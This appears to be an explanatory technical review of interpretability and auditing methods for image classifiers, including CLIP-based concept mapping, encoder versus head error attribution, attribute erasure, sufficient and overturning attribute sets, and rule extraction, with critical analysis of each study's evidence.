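ResNet18 recognised 474 of the 502 trucks in the test set. For these trucks, most of the 72 relevant predicates had high satisfaction probabilities. The exceptions were metallic > tail and predicates involving text, such as text > tail and text > horns. Tail > beak also had a high probability, although trucks have neither tails nor beaks.

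### Encoder errors and head errors

The classifier misclassified 163 test pictures. Hu and colleagues wanted to know whether the encoder had extracted the wrong information or the head had misused the right information. They used CLIP as the reference, so they kept only the 145 that CLIP classified correctly.

For each of these, they mapped ResNet18's embedding into CLIP's space and compared it with captions naming the ten classes. They attributed the error to the encoder if the closest caption named the wrong class. Otherwise, the embedding apparently contained the right information, and they attributed the error to the head. They counted 61 encoder errors and 84 head errors. One picture of a ship was an encoder error because its mapped embedding matched "frog". Another was a head error because its embedding matched "ship" but the head predicted "dog".

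When a picture has both an encoder error and a head error, the method counts only the encoder error, because a new encoder would need a new head anyway. The label "head error" can also be too harsh, since two reasonable heads may disagree about an embedding close to the border between two classes.

To check the method, the researchers damaged the network on purpose by giving some of its neurons random weights, then counted the errors again.

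| Damaged part | Encoder errors | Head errors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61 | 84 |
| Two neurons in each convolutional layer of the encoder | 4,271 | 405 |
| Head | 101 | 4,571 |
| Residual Block 3, counted as part of the encoder | 1,183 | 3,064 |
| Residual Block 3, counted as part of the head | 438 | 3,809 |

The second and third rows support the method. The third also indicates how accurate the map is. Damaging only the head left the mapped embeddings unchanged, and they still matched the right class for 4,571 of the 4,672 misclassified pictures (98%). The undamaged network had classified at least 40 of the other 101 correctly, so the map probably caused those mismatches rather than the encoder. Some of the 61 encoder errors in the undamaged network may also be failures of the map.

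The last two rows are less encouraging. The method attributed 72% of the errors caused by damaging Residual Block 3 to the head, even though the block is a group of layers inside the encoder. Hu and colleagues call this surprising. Counting the block as part of the head reduced the number of encoder errors, as it should, so comparing several ways of dividing the network might help find a fault. A single division can attribute errors to the wrong part, and some of the original 84 head errors may have started in the encoder.

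### Wheels and text in the truck errors

CLIP correctly classified 22 of the 28 trucks that ResNet18 had missed. The method attributed eight of these 22 ResNet18 errors to the encoder and 14 to the head. Hu and colleagues compared the heat map for each group with the one for correctly classified trucks.

In the encoder group, ten of the 72 relevant predicates differed by 0.25 to 0.45. Four compared wheels with tail, long-snout, wings and patterned, and four compared text with horns, long-snout, wet and patterned. The other two were tall > long-snout and long > tail. In the head group, only wheels > wings and text > tail differed by more than 0.2. The researchers concluded that the classifier seems to be at fault specifically when it processes wheels or text.

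Eight pictures is a small sample for that conclusion. Each picture changes a probability by 0.125, so a difference of 0.25 amounts to two trucks, and these ten predicates had the largest differences of the 72. Across all 324 cells, the average difference was 0.115 for encoder errors and 0.077 for head errors. Hu and colleagues attribute the larger difference for encoder errors to the heat maps describing the encoder's output. But chance alone would make the average difference about 1.3 times as large for eight pictures as for 14, and the observed ratio was 1.5.

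The method gave a clearer result for adversarial pictures, which contain tiny changes designed to fool the classifier. PGD, a standard attack, changed each pixel by at most 8 of 255 brightness levels, and ResNet18 then misclassified every picture. The method attributed 93% of these errors to the encoder. For trucks, most of the relevant predicates changed noticeably, including wheels > tail, while a few, such as rectangular > horns, barely changed.

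### Flagging errors at run time

Hu and colleagues also used heat maps to flag doubtful predictions while a classifier is running, when the right answer is unknown. For each class, they made one heat map from pictures the classifier had labelled correctly and another from pictures it had wrongly assigned to the class. In each map, they marked a predicate "yes" if it held in at least 60% of the pictures and "no" otherwise. The system compares a new picture's heat map with these two and flags the prediction if it matches the second better. It scores each match by dividing the number of predicates true in both of the maps being compared by the number true in at least one.

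The researchers used three quarters of the test pictures to build the heat maps and the rest to test them. For adversarial pictures, they built the "wrong" map from pictures altered by the attack being tested.

| Kind of fault | Faulty cases flagged | Sound cases passed |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, limited change per pixel | 67.8% | 79.2% |
| FAB | 68.3% | 95.0% |
| FGSM | 74.0% | 94.3% |
| Mixture of attacks | 63.1% | 84.7% |
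| PGD, limited total change | 9.7% | 91.7% |
| Ordinary misclassifications | 16.3% | 95.1% |

The low figure for the second version of PGD matters little, because the classifier still got 96.3% of those pictures right. The low figure for ordinary misclassifications is more serious. At these rates, a check of the whole test set would flag about 27 of the 163 errors and nearly 240 correct predictions, so roughly one flag in ten would be justified.

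The results for single classes look better but are hard to reconcile with the total. Among pictures labelled "truck", the system flagged 80% of the errors but also 39% of the correct predictions. For equines, it flagged half of the errors and 92% of the correct predictions. It caught at least half of the errors in every class, so the total of 16.3% can't be an average of the class results, and the paper doesn't explain how the two relate. Only about 40 misclassified pictures across all ten classes were left for testing, so the 80% for trucks could mean four out of five. The introduction gives a detection accuracy of about 80% for both adversarial inputs and misclassifications, which is misleading for the latter.

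Running CLIP alongside the classifier would catch far more, since CLIP was right about 145 of the 163 pictures. Hu and colleagues consider CLIP too slow to run this way, while their method needs only the linear map and stored heat maps. The version of CLIP they used was also only 14.8% accurate when they altered the pictures' brightness.

In *Fighting AI with AI* (2025), Gopinath and Păsăreanu, who worked on both studies, later proposed using the map to CLIP and the division into encoder and head errors for aircraft perception. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (2026) also uses rules about embeddings to monitor systems, and warns that closeness between embeddings may not match the logical distinctions the rules need.

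### What a true predicate shows

Even if wheels > ears is true, it doesn't follow that the classifier predicted "truck" because of the wheels. Mangal and colleagues come close to drawing that conclusion when they describe such rules as a check that the model predicts "truck" for the right reasons.

The satisfaction probabilities can't support that conclusion, because they don't depend on the head. When Hu and colleagues damaged the head, the network misclassified nearly every picture, but the heat map for the test set's trucks would have stayed the same. Suppose an embedding records wheels at 0.8, text at 0.7 and ears at 0.1. One head might calculate the truck score from wheels alone and another from text alone. Wheels > ears is true in both cases, even though the second head ignores wheels.

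The proofs use the head only to exclude embeddings that it wouldn't label "truck". A rule can hold simply because every embedding in the box ranks wheels above ears. An auditor could check for this by running the solver again without the nine conditions on the truck score. If the rule still holds, it doesn't depend on the head.

Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2025) show the problem in *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features*. They gave classifiers pictures containing several objects and used the map to CLIP to find the phrases closest to the whole embedding. For one picture with the prediction "person", the closest phrases included "sedan shape", "dashboard" and "steering wheel", which describe the car in the scene.

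Their own method first finds the six neurons that contribute most to the prediction and generates an image that activates them strongly. It then maps that image's embedding to CLIP. For the same prediction, this produced "hairstyle", "hair" and "facial expression". The researchers scored both methods by how well the phrases matched their own generated images, which favours their method. But the example shows that a description of the whole embedding can miss what matters for a particular class.

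Even the weaker conclusion, that the embedding contains information about wheels, may not follow. The map is trained to predict CLIP's embedding from ResNet18's. If ResNet18's embedding recorded only the class, the best map would send every truck to the average CLIP embedding of a truck. Wheels would almost certainly score higher than ears for that average, so the predicate would hold for every truck even though the encoder had recorded nothing about wheels. A better test would compare trucks with visible wheels to trucks with hidden wheels.

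Canizales and colleagues checked the map with detectors trained on labelled pictures in the classifier's own embedding space. On one set of pictures, the horn detector averaged 0.77 on ResNet18's embeddings. Mapping the embeddings to CLIP's space and back lowered this to 0.65. When they also removed the horn direction in CLIP's space, the average fell to 0.42, compared with 0.61 when they removed the wing direction instead. The caption direction for horns therefore captures some of what the classifier encodes about horns, but far from all. They mainly erase attributes to see whether the label changes, which directly tests whether the head uses them.

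### Why predicates about text fail

Hu and colleagues interpret the low probabilities for text as a sign that ResNet18 struggles to identify text. But Mangal and colleagues found the same weakness with CLIP's own embeddings, without ResNet18. By their own reasoning, consistently low probabilities suggest a poor measure.

CLIP does respond to text, as the apple labelled "iPod" showed, so the direction for "text" is a more likely cause of the failures. A caption such as "a photo of a text" fits a printed page better than a van with a name on its side, and CLIP may represent what the words say more strongly than the presence of words. Some of the failures may not be errors, since up to 30% of RIVAL10's trucks have no text label.

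Raw similarities for two different attributes are also hard to compare because some captions may be closer than others to pictures in general. Suppose the average picture has a similarity of 0.20 with text and 0.24 with tail. The lettered truck in the earlier example had 0.22 for text and 0.23 for tail, so text > tail was false, even though the truck was 0.02 above average for text and 0.01 below average for tail. A high average similarity for tail would also explain why metallic > tail often failed for trucks and tail > beak usually held.

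In their 2023 study, Moayeri and colleagues avoided this problem when they used the map to search for pictures by setting a separate threshold for each attribute, such as three standard deviations above its average similarity. They also tested how well similarity predicts RIVAL10's attribute labels, on a longer list of 28 attributes that includes colours. The average AUC was 0.8, so a picture with an attribute had a higher similarity to it than a picture without it about 80% of the time. An attribute's general level of similarity cancels out in that test because both pictures are compared on the same attribute, but it doesn't cancel out in a strength predicate, which compares two attributes on one picture.

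Canizales and colleagues reduce the problem by subtracting the average picture embedding from every picture's embedding, and the average caption embedding from every caption's. They do this because CLIP's pictures and captions occupy separate cones of its embedding space. The subtraction also removes most of the difference between attributes' general levels, since the average picture then has no similarity to any attribute. Repeating the satisfaction tests with centred embeddings would show how many of the text failures remain.

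ResNet18 may represent text poorly even if the measure is also poor. Moayeri and colleagues found that most classifiers trained on ImageNet were barely better than chance at recognising digits through the map, although telling a 3 from an 8 is harder than noticing that a van has lettering.

This objection applies less to the comparison between correctly classified and misclassified trucks, because an attribute's general level is the same in both groups. If the misclassified trucks satisfied text predicates less often, the classifier may have missed them because they had no lettering, or because they were blurred or far away. RIVAL10's labels can be used to count how many of the 28 missed trucks carried text. Without relying on CLIP's captions, a detector trained on those labels directly in ResNet18's embedding space would show whether the encoder records lettering.

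## Which sets of attributes are enough to produce or overturn a prediction?

Suppose a classifier labels a picture "truck" whenever its embedding contains wheels and at least one of text and tall. If a tester takes a tall truck with lettering and erases only text or only tall from its embedding, the label stays the same because the other attribute is still there. The tester would wrongly conclude that only wheels matter, but the classifier would label the bakery's car "truck" because it has both wheels and text. The RIVAL10 test that greyed out one attribute at a time can also miss attributes that substitute for each other.

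The tester has to erase several attributes at once to see what text does here. A sufficient set contains just enough attributes to preserve the prediction after the tester erases every other listed attribute. This truck has two, {wheels, text} and {wheels, tall}. An overturning set contains just enough attributes to change the prediction when the tester erases them all. The truck also has two of these, {wheels} and {text, tall}. No attribute can be left out of either kind of set, but sets of the same kind can differ in size. Researchers call sufficient and overturning sets abductive and contrastive explanations, respectively.

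Each set applies to a single image. For a low truck with lettering, the only sufficient set is {wheels, text}, and erasing text alone overturns the prediction. Testing one attribute at a time would reveal the shortcut on that truck but miss it on the tall truck.

### Why every sufficient set shares a member with every overturning set

In the example, {wheels, text} shares wheels with {wheels} and text with {text, tall}. Every sufficient set must share at least one attribute with every overturning set. Otherwise, a tester could erase the whole overturning set and leave the sufficient set intact, and the label would have to both change and stay the same, which is impossible.

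In *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*, Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020) proved that the sufficient sets are exactly the smallest sets that share an attribute with every overturning set, and vice versa. Anyone who knows all the sets of one kind can therefore work out all the sets of the other.

An attribute therefore overturns the prediction by itself only if it belongs to every sufficient set. Testing one attribute at a time finds only those attributes. But *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) points out that any attribute in some sufficient set also belongs to some overturning set, so a tester who tries large enough combinations will eventually find one that includes text.

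Ignatiev and colleagues examined a classifier that told real handwritten digits from computer-generated ones by finding sets of pixels that could overturn its predictions. For one real 6, changing a single pixel was often enough to change the label, and many of these pixels were at the edge of the picture, away from the digit. The classifier had learned to use a few grey pixels that the generator tended to leave there and that real digits seldom have.

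### From pixels to named attributes

In May 2026, Canizales and colleagues applied the same idea to named attributes. Their method converts a classifier's embedding into CLIP's space with a linear map, erases the chosen attributes there, converts the result back, and runs the classifier's head on it.

Strictly, a set is sufficient only if the label stays the same under every combination of erasures among the other attributes. With 300 attributes on the list and ten in the set, there are 2²⁹⁰ combinations. Canizales and colleagues avoid checking them all by assuming that the head is monotonic, meaning that restoring an erased attribute never moves the label away from the original one. They then need to run the head only once, with every attribute outside the set erased. If the label stays the same in that run, restoring attributes can't change it.

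A set of attributes that is enough to produce a label may stop being enough when other attributes are restored. For example, an embedding that retains only "wheels" and "metallic" might get the label "truck" until the tester restores an attribute that favours "car". To measure how often this happens, the researchers took the 50 most widely shared sets for each group of pictures, tried each set on five pictures, and restored ten random attributes one after another. The sets preserved the label in 72% of the checks for cars that a ResNet18 had recognised, and in 65% for trucks that it had misclassified. Across all the groups with enough pictures, the figure ranged from 53% to 99%.

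Canizales and colleagues conclude that monotonicity holds in the great majority of cases, but 53% is only a slight majority, and even 72% leaves many exceptions. Without monotonicity, passing the quick check shows only that a set preserves the label when all other attributes are erased. The set need not share an attribute with every set that overturns the prediction.

The quick check is more reliable for overturning sets. The researchers prove that it gives the same smallest overturning sets as the strict definition, whether or not the head is monotonic. However, two of their search procedures shrink a large set by dropping one attribute at a time. If the head isn't monotonic, these procedures can stop at a set that still contains a smaller overturning set.

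### Three ways to erase an attribute

Attribute directions overlap, so erasing one attribute can disturb others. Canizales and colleagues' own method, orthogonal erasure, looks for the smallest change that brings the erased attributes' scores to zero and leaves the other listed scores as they were. A score here is the dot product of the embedding with an attribute's direction. The solution is

r = z − C G⁺ (Cᵀz − t)

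where z is the original embedding and r the new one. The columns of C are the attribute directions, so Cᵀz lists the current scores, and t lists the desired ones. G = CᵀC records how much the directions overlap, and G⁺ is its inverse, or the nearest equivalent when some directions are redundant.

For example, let wheels = (1, 0), text = (0.6, 0.8) and z = (1, 1). The scores are 1 for wheels and 1.4 for text. To erase text, the target is t = (1, 0), so Cᵀz − t = (0, 1.4). Multiplying by G⁺ gives (−1.3125, 2.1875), and multiplying that by C gives (0, 1.75). The new embedding is

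r = (1, 1) − (0, 1.75) = (1, −0.75)

Its wheels score is still 1, and its text score is 0.6 − 0.6 = 0. Subtracting the text component from z would also have reduced the text score to 0, but the result, (0.16, −0.12), has a wheels score of only 0.16.

Protecting wheels means the embedding has to move by 1.75 instead of 1.4. The more similar the two directions are, the further it has to move. If the cosine between wheels and text were 0.9 instead of 0.6, erasing the same text score would take a shift of 3.2, more than twice the length of z. An embedding moved that far may not resemble that of any real picture, so the head's output for it is weaker evidence of how the classifier treats photographs.

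The second method comes from *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)* (2024). It rebuilds the embedding as a weighted sum of attribute directions, using as few directions as possible and no negative weights, then deletes the unwanted terms. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) describes the method's original purpose as interpreting CLIP by showing which attributes it detects in a picture. In the example, z = 0.25 × wheels + 1.25 × text, so deleting text leaves (0.25, 0). The wheels score falls to 0.25, but the text score is still 0.15 because the wheels direction points partly towards text.

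SpLiCE can also change an embedding even when it erases nothing, because its weighted sum only approximates the original. For VGG19, an older image network, this approximation error alone often changed the label, so Canizales and colleagues dropped SpLiCE for that network.

*LEACE* (2023) uses examples with and without the attribute to find what to remove from the embeddings. It rescales the embeddings so that they vary equally in every direction, removes the direction in which the two groups differ on average, and reverses the rescaling. Both groups then have the same average embedding. The paper proves that this is necessary and sufficient to prevent any linear classifier from predicting the attribute better than a constant guess. The guarantee covers the examples used for fitting, and a non-linear classifier may still recover the attribute.

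LEACE requires labels showing which pictures have the attribute. Canizales and colleagues say people assigned these labels, but RIVAL10 has them for only 18 attributes, and the paper doesn't explain where the labels for the other attributes came from.

A spurious attribute causes a further problem for LEACE because it is correlated with the class. In the earlier example, text appeared on 75% of trucks and 10% of cars. Suppose an embedding has just two numbers, one that is 1 for trucks and 0 for cars, and another that is 1 for pictures with text and 0 for the rest. The first number averages 0.88 in pictures with text and 0.22 in the others, and LEACE removes that difference too. For a truck with text, the first number falls from 1 to 0.62, which lowers the truck score of a head that uses only this number, even though that head never used text. For a truck without text, the first number rises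 to 1.28, so it now differs between trucks with and without text.

He, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that this conflict is general. When a yes-or-no attribute is associated with one of two classes, erasing it across the whole dataset must either destroy the linear evidence for the class or leave the attribute readable within the classes. They tested LEACE on 85 pairs of CelebA labels, and the attribute remained detectable within classes for all four encoders. Their own variant removes only the average differences within each class. In the two-number example, it would erase the second number and keep the first.

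When erasing an attribute with LEACE overturns a prediction, the erasure may also have removed other evidence for the class. This is most likely when the attribute is strongly correlated with the class, as are the attributes an auditor suspects of being spurious.

### Searching for the sets

A list of 300 attributes has 2³⁰⁰ subsets, so no search can try them all. Canizales and colleagues compare three procedures.

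NaiveEnum tries each attribute alone and then in pairs, which makes 45,150 candidates for 300 attributes. It skips any pair containing an attribute it has already found to be enough on its own, and it doesn't try larger sets.

XpEnum, adapted from Ignatiev and colleagues, exploits the overlap between the two kinds of set. It proposes a smallest set that shares a member with every overturning set found so far, and erases everything else. If the label survives, the proposal contains a sufficient set. If the label changes, the erased attributes contain an overturning set. Either way, the procedure shrinks the result, records it and makes a new proposal. On the tall truck with lettering, it could run as follows:

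| Attributes kept | Label | Set recorded after shrinking |
|---|---|---|
| none | not truck | overturning: {text, tall} |
| text | not truck | overturning: {wheels} |
| wheels, text | truck | sufficient: {wheels, text} |
| wheels, tall | truck | sufficient: {wheels, tall} |

No further proposal is possible, so the search is complete. Finding the smallest proposal is hard in general, although *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (2023) notes that modern solvers manage it in practice. Canizales and colleagues stopped after 250 proposals per picture.

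To find sets that many pictures share, XpSatEnum starts with the sets XpEnum found for individual pictures and tries each one on all the other pictures in the group.

With orthogonal erasure or SpLiCE, XpEnum took five to ten minutes for 700 pictures, NaiveEnum took up to two hours, and XpSatEnum took several hours. LEACE has to compute a new transformation for every combination of attributes, and searches with it often reached the ten-hour limit. They found sets of attributes that overturn a prediction, but almost none that are enough to produce one.

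### Stability and coverage

The experiments covered five classifiers. CLIP itself, which chose classes by comparing pictures with captions, had a list of 150 attributes. Two ResNet18 networks had lists of 300, and two VGG19 networks had lists of 200. One ResNet18 and one VGG19 classified RIVAL10 pictures, and the other two classified EuroSAT, a set of 27,000 satellite pictures in ten classes such as river, pasture and annual crop. The attributes were common caption words, chosen for how strongly they registered in each classifier's embeddings.

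The researchers looked for sets of attributes shared by a group of pictures that a classifier had treated alike, such as all the cars it recognised or all the trucks it missed. They used at most 700 pictures per group and kept only those whose label changed when they erased every attribute on their list. They therefore excluded pictures that the classifier recognised by something not on the list before the search began.

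The stability test compared the lists of most frequent sets in two random halves of each group. In most cases the lists overlapped far more than chance would explain, which shows that the results don't depend on a few unusual pictures. But both halves used the same map, attribute directions and erasure method, so a flaw in any of these could produce equally stable results.

A few sets also covered most of each group. For each of the four groups in the main results, five sets or fewer were enough to cover every picture with at least one erasure method, and ten were usually enough with the other methods. Sets of one or two attributes tended to apply to more pictures than larger sets. When the researchers pooled pictures from different groups, each set covered a smaller share, which suggests that the sets reflect what the pictures in a group have in common.

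Full coverage is less impressive because each picture has so many sets. With orthogonal erasure and XpSatEnum, correctly classified cars averaged 548 sufficient sets and 1,602 overturning sets each. Lakes that VGG19 mistook for pasture averaged 10,234 sufficient sets each. Five sets that cover a group may therefore be easy to find, and other sets may describe the same pictures quite differently.

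### Cars and misclassified trucks

The appendix lists the sets that applied to the most pictures. The table below shows some of them for ResNet18 on RIVAL10. A plus sign means the attribute is stronger than average in the picture, and a minus sign means it is weaker. Percentages are shares of the group.

| Pictures | Erasure | Sufficient sets | Overturning sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognised cars | Orthogonal | flight− (88%); taxi+ (86%); drive+, pet− (85%) | drive+, flight−, animal−, wild−, hunter−, farm− (19%) |
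| Recognised cars | SpLiCE | wagon+, continental+, golf+, civic+ (17%) | civic+ (47%); wagon+, civic+ (45%) |
| Recognised cars | LEACE | none found | wheel+, barrier− (89%); civic+ (88%) |
| Misclassified trucks | Orthogonal | taxi+ (63%); tail− (45%); whip+ (45%) | taxi+ (55%); whip+ (48%) |
| Misclassified trucks | SpLiCE | wagon+, van+, civic+ (10%) | van+ (65%); civic+ (38%) |
| Misclassified trucks | LEACE | none found | civic+ (75%); taxi+ (70%); van+ (65%) |

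An attribute with a minus sign can count as evidence because the embeddings are centred. Erasing flight from a car's embedding raises its flight score from below average to average, which removes a reason not to label the picture "plane". For 88% of the cars, this evidence against flight was enough to keep the label when everything else on the list was erased. The list also includes "civic", "golf" and "continental", which are also names of car models.

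For the misclassified trucks, a set of attributes is sufficient if keeping only that set preserves the wrong label. Keeping only the taxi attribute preserved it for 63% of the trucks, which suggests that ResNet18 represented them much like cars. Erasing taxi changed the label for 55%, though not necessarily to "truck", because any change of label counts as overturning the prediction. All of the percentages are consistent with a group of 40 pictures, in which case 55% would be 22 trucks.

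We can learn little from these results about which visual properties ResNet18 uses. A taxi is a kind of car, so learning that "taxi" is sufficient for "car" is close to learning that looking like a car is sufficient. The direction for "taxi" presumably combines wheels, a car's body, a road and perhaps a lit sign with lettering, and the test can't separate them. The researchers removed words that were too similar to the class names, but evidently kept "taxi", "van" and "wagon".

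Neither text nor wheels appears among the leading sets for the misclassified trucks, so the experiment doesn't settle whether ResNet18 mishandles those attributes, as was suspected in the earlier case study. The appendix also lists no sets for trucks that the classifier recognised. To find out whether text supports the label "truck", an auditor would have to repeat the search on recognised trucks, using a list of plain visual properties such as RIVAL10's 18 attributes.

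The results also depend heavily on the erasure method. Erasing Civic overturned the label for 88% of the recognised cars with LEACE and 47% with SpLiCE, but Civic isn't among the leading overturning sets for orthogonal erasure. A set that appears under all three methods would be better evidence than one that appears under only one.

### Water, sausages and poor maps

Canizales and colleagues also measured how many of the sets were plausible. They used a language model, Gemini 3 Pro, to label which attributes were relevant to each class. A set counted as fully plausible if every attribute with a plus sign was relevant and every attribute with a minus sign was irrelevant, and as fully implausible if the reverse was true. They plot the shares without giving numbers, but report that plausible sets outnumbered implausible ones and that a substantial share were only partly plausible. CLIP generally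 had the most plausible sets, followed by ResNet18, and VGG19 had the fewest.

Many partly plausible sets combine a relevant attribute with one that only accompanies the class, such as water for ships. The researchers tested such sets by using an image generator to remove the attributes from photographs. For one ship, the set was {sea, freight}. They replaced the sea with plain white, dirt or grass and removed the freight from the deck, and the classifier still predicted "ship". Across all the classes they tried, 96% of the edited pictures kept their original label.

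The edited pictures' embeddings still scored positively for the attributes that were no longer visible. Canizales and colleagues infer that encoders fill them in from the context. Alternatively, CLIP's direction for "sea" may partly represent ships, since captions that mention the sea often accompany pictures of ships. In either case, an overturning set that contains "sea" doesn't show that the water in the photograph matters. The noise tests described earlier are better evidence for that because they changed the water itself.

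Some sets are much harder to explain. One of the five most common sets for ships that CLIP recognised was {boat, sausage, wreck, sea}. Either "fairy" or "coal" was enough for CLIP to label satellite pictures "annual crop". VGG19's sufficient sets for the same class included "modest", "memorial", "jacket" and "ghost", each of which applied to at least 86% of the pictures.

The researchers caution that VGG19's poor results may come from its map to CLIP's space and not from how it classifies images. The map compresses VGG19's embedding from 4,096 numbers to 512. In the horn-detector check described earlier, converting to CLIP's space and back lowered VGG19's average from 0.99 to 0.44, even though nothing was erased. If a label changes after such a conversion, the conversion itself may be the cause.

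A poor map between two unlike models is a less likely cause of the "sausage" result, because that result came from CLIP. The sufficiency test may be responsible. To check a set of four attributes, the method erases the other 146 at once, which can push the embedding far from those of real pictures. If the direction for "sausage" overlaps slightly with directions that matter for ships, keeping it could be just enough to preserve the label. Testing the set on ship images with fewer attributes erased would show whether "sausage" contributes anything under more realistic conditions.

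### Sufficient sets without names

*OPTIMUS-Prime* (Hoarau, Zhu and Nguyen, June 2026) builds sufficient sets from individual numbers in the embedding, without a list of attributes or a map to CLIP. The paper calls these numbers concepts, although they have no names. The method requires a linear head and an embedding whose numbers all lie between 0 and 1.

The method lets the numbers outside a set take any value from 0 to 1, instead of erasing them, and calculates the worst case. Suppose the truck score minus the car score is 4x₁ + x₂ − 3x₃, and a picture's values are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. The difference is 3.8, so the label is "truck". If only x₁ is fixed, the worst case is x₂ = 0 and x₃ = 1, which gives a difference of 3.6 − 3 = 0.6. The set {x₁} therefore guarantees that truck beats car. With more classes, the worst-case difference must be positive against each of the other classes.

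This guarantee is stronger than the one for named attributes. It covers every intermediate value as well as presence and absence, and it needs no monotonicity assumption because the worst case of a weighted sum is easy to calculate exactly. To find a set, the method starts with all the numbers and drops them one by one as long as the worst case stays positive.

The resulting sets are very large even on a task with only three classes (cats, dogs and birds), where they contained on average 354 to 434 of the embedding's 512 numbers, depending on the order of removal. One reason is that the worst case includes combinations of values that no picture produces, as do the boxes used to prove rules about trucks.

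Nobody can interpret a list of 354 unnamed numbers, so Hoarau and colleagues display each set as a heat map of the picture. The guarantee applies to the numbers, not to the highlighted pixels. Like other heat maps, these show a location without identifying the attribute. An auditor could use the method to narrow down which numbers matter and then look for pictures that activate them.

Soria, Chihani and colleagues (2025), in *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks*, found the same problem of size in a different kind of classifier. Prototype-based networks compare parts of a picture with stored parts of training pictures, called prototypes, and usually justify a label by showing the few closest matches. On six of the seven datasets tested, the ten closest matches were on average too few to guarantee the label.

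The sets that guaranteed a prediction were much larger when the predicted label was wrong. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, one version of the method needed an average of 6.6 comparisons between picture parts and prototypes for correct labels and 19.4 for incorrect ones. On a dataset of 200 bird species, it needed 671 for correct labels and 98,000 for incorrect ones, which was every comparison the network made. Soria and colleagues suggest that a large sufficient set could serve as a warning that a prediction is unreliable, even when the set is too long to read.

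## How can an audit find attributes that nobody thought to list?

An auditor who tests a bird classifier against RIVAL10's 18 attributes can't discover that it relies on bird feeders, because "feeder" isn't one of them. Canizales and colleagues used lists of up to 300 caption words, but they too could find only what someone had put on the list before the audit started.

Neuhaus and colleagues found the feeder without listing attributes in advance, but a person had to inspect ten directions for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Other methods use software to do more of the naming, starting from the network's filters, the weights in its classification head, or descriptions of the pictures.

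### Rules made from filters

A convolutional network such as a ResNet applies small detectors, called filters, at every position in a picture. Each filter produces a grid of numbers showing how strongly it responded at each position. *ERIC* (Townsend, Kasioumis and Inakoshi, 2020) converts these grids into logical rules. It reduces each grid to one number, the sum of its absolute values, and counts the filter as "on" for a picture if this number exceeds the filter's average over the training pictures. It then builds a decision tree that predicts the network's label from which filters are on. Each path through the tree is a rule, such as "if filters 3 and 7 are on and filter 6 is off, the label is 'driveway'".

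One of their networks classified test pictures of desert roads, driveways and forest roads with 90.2% accuracy. The 31 rules extracted from it, which had 171 conditions in total, reached 81.6%. Some of the loss presumably comes from the on/off step, which treats a filter just above its average the same as one far above it. The 8.6-point gap means that the rules and the network disagreed on at least 8.6% of the pictures, and the rules can't explain the network's labels for those.

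Townsend and colleagues named the filters by hand after looking at the pictures that activated each one most. Padalkar, Wang and Gupta (2024), in *NeSyFOLD*, automated this step and used a rule learner that can state exceptions. For trucks, it might produce the following (an invented example):

truck: filter 31 is on, unless exception 1 applies
exception 1: filter 8 is on and filter 40 is off

To name the filters, the software compares where each one responds with regions that people have outlined and named in ADE20K, a collection of scene photographs. If filters 31, 8 and 40 match wheels, rear windows and text, the rule becomes "a vehicle with wheels is a truck, unless it has a rear window and no text". The bakery's car has both a rear window and text, so the exception doesn't apply and the rule classifies it as a truck. An auditor could learn from the rule that text can have this effect,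 without having suspected it beforehand.

The rules replace every layer after the last convolutional one, creating a new classifier, and the program that runs them can list the conditions behind each label. The rules therefore describe the new classifier exactly, but they describe the original network only as far as the two agree. Editing the rules changes the new classifier, so it might also be a way to correct it.

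Shorter rule sets are easier to check. Padalkar and colleagues found that training the network to use its filters more sparingly made the rule set much smaller without lowering its accuracy. In *Improving Interpretability and Accuracy in Neuro-Symbolic Rule Extraction Using Class-Specific Sparse Filters*, Padalkar, Lee and colleagues (2025) added a training penalty that pushes filter outputs towards fully on or fully off, so less information is lost when the outputs are converted to on/off values. Rule sets shrank by 53% on average and accuracy rose by 9% over previous methods, leaving the rules about 3% less accurate than the original network.

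Vision transformers have no filters of this kind. *Symbolic Rule Extraction From Attention-Guided Sparse Representations in Vision Transformers* (Padalkar and Gupta, 2025) therefore adds a layer in which only a few numbers are active for any picture, and extracts the rules from those numbers. An auditor checking an existing transformer this way would get rules that describe a modified version of it.

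The names still come from a list, because the software can use only the kinds of region outlined in ADE20K. A filter that responds to a photographer's stamp would get a wrong name or none, but it would still appear in the rules, so an auditor could look at the pictures that activate it. Filters that respond to several unrelated things are harder to deal with, since one name can't describe them.

### A head with only a few inputs

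In 2021, researchers tried a simpler way to reduce what an auditor has to inspect. Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, kept the encoder and trained a new head that ignores most of the embedding. A ResNet-50's embedding has 2,048 numbers, or features, and an ordinary head uses all of them for every class. The new head's training loss includes the penalty

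λ [ (1 − α)/2 × Σβ² + α × Σ|β| ]

where the β's are the head's weights, λ sets the strength of the penalty, and α sets the balance between the two sums. The second sum removes features. Lowering a weight from 0.1 to 0 reduces it by as much as lowering a weight from 1.1 to 1, so weights that contribute little to the fit end up at exactly zero. The first sum alone would only make them small.

With 20 to 30 features per class, the sparse head was 72.2% accurate on ImageNet, compared with 74.0% for the ordinary one. When both heads could use only the ten features with the largest weights, the sparse head's accuracy fell to 69.8% and the ordinary head's to 58.5%. Inspecting the top few features of an ordinary head can therefore miss many of the features it relies on, which may be one reason Singla and Feizi's five neurons per class did not include the bird feeder.

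To test whether people could understand the sparse head, the researchers showed annotators five of its features for an unnamed class, with their weights, and asked which of three pictures the network would rate highest for that class. Annotators chose correctly 63.0% of the time, compared with 35.6% when they saw features from the ordinary head, which is close to the 33.3% expected from guessing.

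Other annotators named each feature by looking at pictures from two classes that strongly activated it. They described what the pictures had in common and judged whether it was part of the objects or their surroundings. Using two classes helps because pictures of a single class share many things that have nothing to do with the feature. One feature for "ballplayer" was a chain-link fence, and one for "snorkel" was water. When the researchers edited fences or water into pictures of other things, the sparse head consistently changed its label to "ballplayer" or "snorkel".

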